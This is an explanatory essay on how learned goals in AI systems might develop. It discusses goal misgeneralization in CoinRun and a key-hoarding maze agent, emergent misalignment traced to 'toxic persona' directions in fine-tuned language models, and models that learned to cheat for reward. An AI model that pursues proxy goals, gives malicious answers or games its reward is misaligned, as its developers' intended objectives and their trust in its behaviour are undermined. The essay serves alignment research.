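Researchers have followed attention heads from one role to another, but each head did a narrow job, such as copying a label. A learned goal is an outcome that a whole network pursues across many situations, so it may depend on many parts with different histories. Researchers have proposed three main routes by which such a goal could develop from something else, and have observed parts of each route but not a complete history.

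### Telling a goal from a habit

A well-known example of an unintended goal comes from a video game called CoinRun. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent, a program that chooses actions, to play the game. Their method, reinforcement learning, strengthens actions that lead to reward. The agent started at the left of each level, dodged enemies and obstacles, and earned a reward for touching a coin, which always lay at the far right during training. When the team moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

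Training had not separated "get the coin" from "get to the end", since both earned the same reward. Similarly, Carlsmith (2023) suggests in *Scheming AIs* that a model rewarded for collecting gold coins might learn to seek gold things in general, and nobody would notice until it met a gold cupcake that was easier to reach than a coin. More varied training can separate such goals. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly improved the agent's behaviour. Shah and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, spread the coins over the last 20% of each level, and their agent learned to find coins anywhere.

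Counting coins is a poor way to detect the problem, because an agent that always runs to the right often hits the coin by accident. In a later paper, *CoinRun* (2023), the standard agent collected the coin in 59.13% of levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The standard agent may have done better only because it had learned to avoid monsters and lava.

Running to the end of a level could also be a habit, a fixed routine that training has stamped in. To separate the two, Langosco and colleagues compared how well each explains the path an agent takes:

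*P* = *G* / (*G* + *H*)

Here *G* is the probability of the path averaged over the goals the agent might have, *H* is the probability of the path averaged over the fixed routines the agent might be following, and *P* is the probability that the agent has a goal. The team calculated these for an agent in a small grid. The table's two middle columns give the negative logarithms of *G* and *H*, so a lower number means a better explanation of the path.

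| What the agent did | Goal | Routine | Probability of a goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the target in its usual place | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Went to the usual place after the target had moved | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Got stuck when it started from a new place | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Reached the target wherever it was | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

By this measure, the agent that went to the old location was pursuing a goal, though the wrong one, while the agent that got stuck had only memorised a route.

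The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, so for CoinRun the team relied on the agent's behaviour. The agent coped with new levels, which a memorised sequence of moves could not have done, but it is less clear what it was pursuing. When the team made the end wall permeable, the agent passed through and kept going right all 114 times it reached the wall. Moving right while avoiding obstacles is closer to a habit than trying to reach the end is, so CoinRun is a borderline example of a learned goal.

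### Rules of thumb that grow into goals

Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed one route in 2022, in a theory of human values. According to CHAI's *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), values are shards, which are influences on decisions that are shaped by reward and become active in particular contexts. For example, seeing a friend smile is rewarding, and the reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it, such as deciding to visit the friend. The AI safety research podcast AXRP (2023) describes the theory as focusing on what AI training has in common with human learning within a lifetime.

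In a network, the precursor might be a rule such as "step onto a key if it is next to you". This rule would become part of a goal if the network later learned to plan and the same preference led it to choose long routes to keys that were out of sight.

There is a theoretical reason to expect simple rules to come first. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) points out that training adjusts each part of a network given the state of the rest. Training doesn't favor a part that helps only in combination with others until those others exist, so parts with few dependencies should develop first. Prum's order for feathers, with the tube before the barb ridges, follows the same logic.

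The best evidence on early learning comes from Brown and Young's *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026). They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object of a particular colour and shape, such as a red cross, and then trained some of them on another object. Finally, they put every agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first, testing 276 different pairs 100 times each.

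Nothing in the basic training had required a choice between objects, so the agents might have behaved erratically. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and modelled its choices as

*P*(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

where *s*_A and *s*_B are the scores of the two objects. They fitted the scores on three quarters of the data. In the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent reached more often 89.73% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

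These preferences depended on the whole course of training. A colour or shape that an agent learned to seek in the first stage usually kept some value after the second, even if the second never rewarded it. If the objects in the two stages shared a feature, that feature gained value and the new feature gained much less than it otherwise would have. Swapping the order of the stages could therefore change the agent's final preferences.

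This shows that early goals can persist and shape later ones. But the agents already had a goal at the end of the first stage, so the study did not record a rule of thumb turning into a goal. Brown and Young also measured only behaviour in this experiment, so the results do not show which parts of the network carried a preference from one stage to the next.

Details of the set-up may also affect which property a goal attaches to. Brown and Young's agents generalised more by shape than by colour, whereas one of Langosco's agents, trained to reach a yellow line, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

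### Means that become ends

An agent may also come to pursue for its own sake something that was useful only for getting something else. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent in a maze where it earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test reversed this ratio, which made half the keys useless, but the agent still went after all of them before opening the last chest. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the pictures of keys in its inventory at the corner of the screen.

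This is a clearer learned goal than running right, because the keys were in different places in every maze. Hubinger and colleagues had explained two years earlier why training might produce such a goal. If pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, an agent that maximises button presses behaves exactly like one that maximises light. Pursuing a stand-in such as button presses also takes less computation, because the network does not have to compute how the stand-in leads to the intended goal. In the same way, a child avoids stubbing a toe without calculating how the injury might affect its chances of having children 20 years later.

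But "become" describes a change over time, and Langosco and colleagues studied agents only after training. Their experiment shows that an agent can pursue a means as an end, but not that the agent ever collected keys only to open chests.

Sometimes the training signal rewards a means as if it were an end. Developers often learn a reward function from people's choices, and people choose things that will be useful later as well as things they enjoy now. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) analyses a world with three states. An agent waits for a long time in an ordinary state, passes through an intermediate state with a reward of −1, and then reaches a state with a large reward, *M*, which sends it back to the start. Suppose the learned reward function wrongly gives the intermediate state a reward of *M*/20, and the wait is about 100 steps. Staying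 in the intermediate state then earns *M*/20 per step, while completing the cycle earns about *M*/100 per step. The agent therefore stays there for ever, although its true reward is −1 per step.

Marklund and colleagues prove that in this world any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this result if *M* is large enough and the wait is long enough. A network trained on such a signal could learn to value the means from the start, with no change of role.

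To detect a change, researchers would need to measure whether a network values something as a means or as an end. *Utility Engineering* (2025) offers a partial test of this in language models. It describes 20 scenarios, each with two starting situations that lead to a good or bad outcome with stated probabilities. If a model values a starting situation only for where it leads, the value it assigns to that situation should follow from those probabilities. This description fitted more capable models better. Repeating the test at several checkpoints could reveal a value that no longer depends on the outcome that once explained it.

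### Concepts learned from text

The third route is the best supported. Another team had found that fine-tuning GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code also made it give malicious answers to unrelated questions. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, produced it with bad advice on subjects such as health, law and car maintenance, and then looked inside the model for the cause:

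1. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into many separate directions, on the model's activity as it read some of its pretraining text.
2. They compared the model before and after fine-tuning, and picked 1,000 of the 2.1 million directions whose activity had risen.
3. They pushed the model along each of these directions and kept the 10 that most strongly controlled misaligned answers.
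4. They looked at which texts activated each of the 10 most strongly.

The strongest direction responded most to speech by morally questionable characters, so the team called it the "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o made the model's answers misaligned, and subtracting it from the fine-tuned models made their answers less misaligned. Wang and colleagues suggest that pretraining teaches a model to represent many kinds of character, including bad ones. A bad character is more likely to give bad advice, so fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens that character, including its other traits.

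The direction's activity also rose substantially when 5% of the fine-tuning examples were bad, but misaligned answers did not appear until about 25% of the health examples or 75% of the code examples were bad.

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026) repeated the analysis in four open models and asked where the directions came from. Fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice made 17 to 35% of the models' answers misaligned. In one model, Gemma 3, pushing along a single direction raised the share of misaligned answers to 62% without any misaligned fine-tuning, so the direction could already steer answers before fine-tuning used it. Directions picked at random from the same pool almost never had this effect.

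The team then searched a million web documents for those that activated the harmful directions most. Many were about villains, domination or abuse, and others were sarcastic opinion pieces. Fine-tuning on these human-written texts did not reliably make the models misaligned. But fine-tuning on questions and answers that another model wrote from the same material raised misalignment to as much as 10.42% in Gemma 3, compared with 3.96% for questions and answers based on random documents. Vetter and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may attach a character the model already represents to its role as an assistant.

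The documents came from a public collection because the four models' own training data is secret. They show what activates a direction now, which may differ from what created it during training. The idea of a general switch to an evil character is also in doubt. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) cites an experiment in which telling a model to play an evil character produced a different pattern of harmful answers than fine-tuning did.

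An experiment by Anthropic researchers comes closer to testing the cause. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports emergent misalignment in models that had learned to cheat to earn reward. Training on documents that broke the association between this cheating and bad behaviour removed the misalignment, which suggests that associations learned from text helped spread it.

It is unclear whether the result is a learned goal. Vetter and colleagues tested each model with eight open-ended questions and had another model judge the answers. A model can give villainous answers without pursuing any outcome. The Anthropic experiment also found misaligned behaviour in tasks where the model had to act, which is closer to pursuing a goal, but the studies that identified the directions mainly tested answers.

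| Proposed route | What researchers observed | What they have not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Rules of thumb grow into goals | Goals learned early persist and affect later ones | A rule of thumb turning into a goal |
| Means become ends | A finished agent collects keys it does not need | That it once collected keys only to open chests |
| Concepts from text steer behaviour | Directions that respond to villains' speech can make answers misaligned | That pretraining on such text built the directions, or that the result is a goal |

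### What feathers suggest about tracing a goal

A structure's present use is poor evidence of its first use, as the air spaces in birds' bones show. Someone who had examined only the misaligned GPT-4o might have concluded that training on bad advice had created a part for malice. Naomi Saphra, who studies how language models change during training, warned against this kind of reasoning in *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023). Her title refers to research that explains a finished network without considering how it developed. Similarly, Europeans thought for centuries that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was being a good host, because they did not know how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved.

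A feature of a finished network may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, or a side effect of training. In Quanta Magazine's *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra gives the example of neurons that respond to one class of image, and says that networks perform better if researchers prevent these neurons from forming. Ranadive and colleagues found that suppressing them from the start of training did harm. The two results may differ because of the method or the network, but a part can also be necessary early in training and useless later.

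A feather's filament, shaft and vane probably appeared at different times, and the parts of a goal may have separate histories too. The CoinRun agent's network had an actor, which chose the moves, and a critic, whose estimates of future reward guided the actor's training. The critic gave its highest estimates beside the end wall, whether or not the coin was there, while the actor kept moving right even beyond the wall. Since calling either one "the agent's goal" would leave out the other, a full account of how the agent came to run right would need to trace the history of both.

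Old and new roles can also overlap, as when a swallow uses its tail both to steer and to court. Carlsmith notes that a model may partly pursue the intended goal and partly something else. In the keys-and-chests maze, the agent still used keys to open chests even when it collected too many. Since one role may never have replaced the other, it is safer to measure every known role at each checkpoint than to look for the moment of replacement.

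The real order of events may also be the reverse of a plausible one, as it would be if *Caudipteryx* had descended from animals that could fly. A trained agent that hoards keys could have valued them first as a means and later as an end, or the other way round. The first order sounds natural because people know cases such as someone who starts saving money to buy a house and ends up simply hoarding it. But Hubinger and colleagues predict that a network will often follow the second order, learning to pursue a stand-in first and only later learning how the stand-in relates to the real objective.

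Saphra's essay describes a similar ambiguity in real research. Saphra's team had trained some text classifiers from different random starting points, and the classifiers fell into separate groups that handled new examples differently. The groups might have been different endpoints of training, or one might have been a stage on the way to the other. Saved checkpoints showed that models near the centre of a group became more firmly part of it as training went on, though some others moved to the better group.

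### A hypothetical trace

Suppose a team trains an agent in a keys-and-chests maze for 200 million steps, saves a checkpoint every million steps, and finds that the finished agent hoards keys. They suspect this goal grew out of a simple reflex to grab any key within reach. The example is invented, but it uses only methods that researchers have already applied to neural networks.

1. **Check that there is a goal.** The team tests the agent in new mazes, from new starting points, and in mazes with no chests at all. If it still takes long detours to reach keys, it is neither repeating a memorised route nor collecting keys only to open chests.
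2. **Find the part.** They record the network's activity in pairs of mazes that are identical except that one has a key. The average difference is a direction. They ablate it by removing that direction from the network's activity, and the agent stops making most of its detours but still opens chests.
3. **Follow it back.** At each checkpoint, they repeat the search from scratch. Looking only for the finished direction could miss an early version that pointed another way.
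4. **Ablate it at each checkpoint.** They test two behaviours, taking a key that is one step away and making a detour to a distant one, and also ablate a random direction as a control.

| Training steps | Takes a nearby key, intact | Takes a nearby key, ablated | Makes a detour, intact | Makes a detour, ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 30% | 29% | 2% | 2% |
| 20 million | 85% | 40% | 5% | 4% |
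| 60 million | 95% | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| 200 million | 97% | 50% | 90% | 20% |

In this invented result, the direction already helped the agent take nearby keys by 20 million steps, when the agent rarely made detours. By the end of training, the direction supported both behaviours, so it had gained a new role and kept the old one. The timing matters because ablation at the end of training can mislead. Saphra told Quanta that a neuron may interact strongly with the rest of a network, so disabling it can damage a task that is not its function. There is better evidence of a link when a structure and an ability arise together.

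The direction might have changed what it represented, or other parts of the network might have begun to use the same signal differently. To find out which, the team could replace the early layers of the finished network with those from the 20-million-step checkpoint. If the agent still made its detours, those early layers had hardly changed, and the later layers had learned a new use for the signal.

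The team would then retrain the agent, suppressing the precursor for the first 40 million steps by penalizing activity along the direction. They would check that the reflex had disappeared, since training might rebuild it in other neurons. A control run would get an equal penalty on a random direction. If the agent still hoards keys as usual, the reflex was not necessary, though the original agent might still have developed its goal from it. Similarly, Şahin and colleagues found that language models could learn tasks from examples without first becoming good at copying.

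A single pair of runs would not be enough, because training starts from random weights and results vary between runs. Suppose the team repeats both versions with 20 random seeds each, and 17 of the ordinary agents hoard keys, compared with 6 of the suppressed ones. The difference is 55 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 25, so the reflex probably makes hoarding more likely. At these rates, a single pair of runs would show the expected contrast only about 60% of the time (0.85 × 0.7). The six suppressed agents that still hoarded would show that the goal can also develop in another way.

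Comparing the seeds would also show whether the order was fixed. If the reflex came before the detours in 14 of the 17 ordinary agents that hoarded, and after them in the other three, "the reflex grew into a goal" would describe a common but not necessary history.

### Where the comparison with evolution strains

Gradient descent adjusts a single network, whereas feathers evolved in breeding populations. A better feather spreads because animals that have it leave more offspring, and a neutral one can spread by chance. Training runs with different seeds provide some of the variety of a population, but they do not compete, interbreed or inherit from one another. Selection can also act against a structure that an animal no longer needs, because growing it uses energy. An unused part of a network may remain for much longer if the loss does not penalise it.

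Some critics reject a broader comparison between evolution and training. People often argue that natural selection rewarded reproduction but produced humans who care about food and love, so training may likewise produce a network with a goal its developers didn't intend. Langosco and colleagues make this comparison, as do Hubinger and colleagues. *Shard Theory* (Pope, Turner and colleagues, 2022) includes an essay by Pope titled "Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI", where AGI means AI with general, human-like abilities. Proponents of shard theory instead compare training with what a person learns in one lifetime.

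Hubinger and colleagues themselves point out that evolution selects DNA, which builds a brain only indirectly, so evolution can shape a brain only through what they call an information funnel, but gradient descent sets a network's weights directly. Early humans also could not perceive their genes, whereas a network's inputs may contain a good deal of information about its training objective.

These objections matter most if someone uses evolution to predict which goals a network will learn. The feather comparison supports a narrower claim, that the finished form of a structure is often consistent with several histories, however the structure arose. But it gives no estimate of how often learned goals have precursors with other roles, and the frequency of co-option in animals should not be treated as evidence about networks.

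It is hard to establish that a part of a network at one checkpoint is the same part at a later one. A neuron has a fixed position, but the studies of verb agreement and copying found that a behaviour can move to other attention heads. A direction can also turn gradually. If its cosine similarity between consecutive checkpoints is 0.99, it turns by about 8 degrees each time. If it keeps turning the same way, it will be at right angles to its original position after about 11 checkpoints, even though it looks almost identical from each checkpoint to the next. Feathers have changed just as thoroughly, and biologists still call them homologous because each form descended from the last. A drifting direction can also be traced to its origin, but researchers must follow it through the intermediate checkpoints.

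A goal may also be spread across many parts of a model, leaving no single part to trace. Wang and colleagues found 10 directions that strongly affected misalignment, but none matched the mixture of bad behaviours in any fine-tuned model. Vetter and colleagues found that only about 20% of the directions they had judged promising caused misalignment when tested, and that the directions whose activity had risen most were not the most effective. If several parts can each sustain a goal, ablating one may have no effect, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that it plays no role. The hypothetical team would then have to ablate groups of directions together, and the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of directions.

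Despite these difficulties, researchers can run earlier versions of a network and restart training with one thing changed, which palaeontologists cannot do with extinct animals. Saphra's essay recommends routinely examining several checkpoints and lists public language models, including Pythia, that make this possible. Saphra also warns that observing training is not enough to support a causal claim, which needs an intervention.

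Checkpoints saved too far apart can still miss a change. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned a misaligned GPT-4o almost back to normal in 35 steps. Checkpoints saved every 1,000 steps would include the misaligned model and the nearly normal one, but none of the stages in between.

Researchers often can't use these advantages with the largest models. Saphra told Quanta that companies rarely share intermediate checkpoints, and that access to more than one training run of a large model is rarer still. Vetter and colleagues had only finished models whose pretraining data was secret. They could identify which kinds of text activate the harmful directions, but they lacked the computing power to test directly whether adding or removing such text during pretraining affects whether the directions form.
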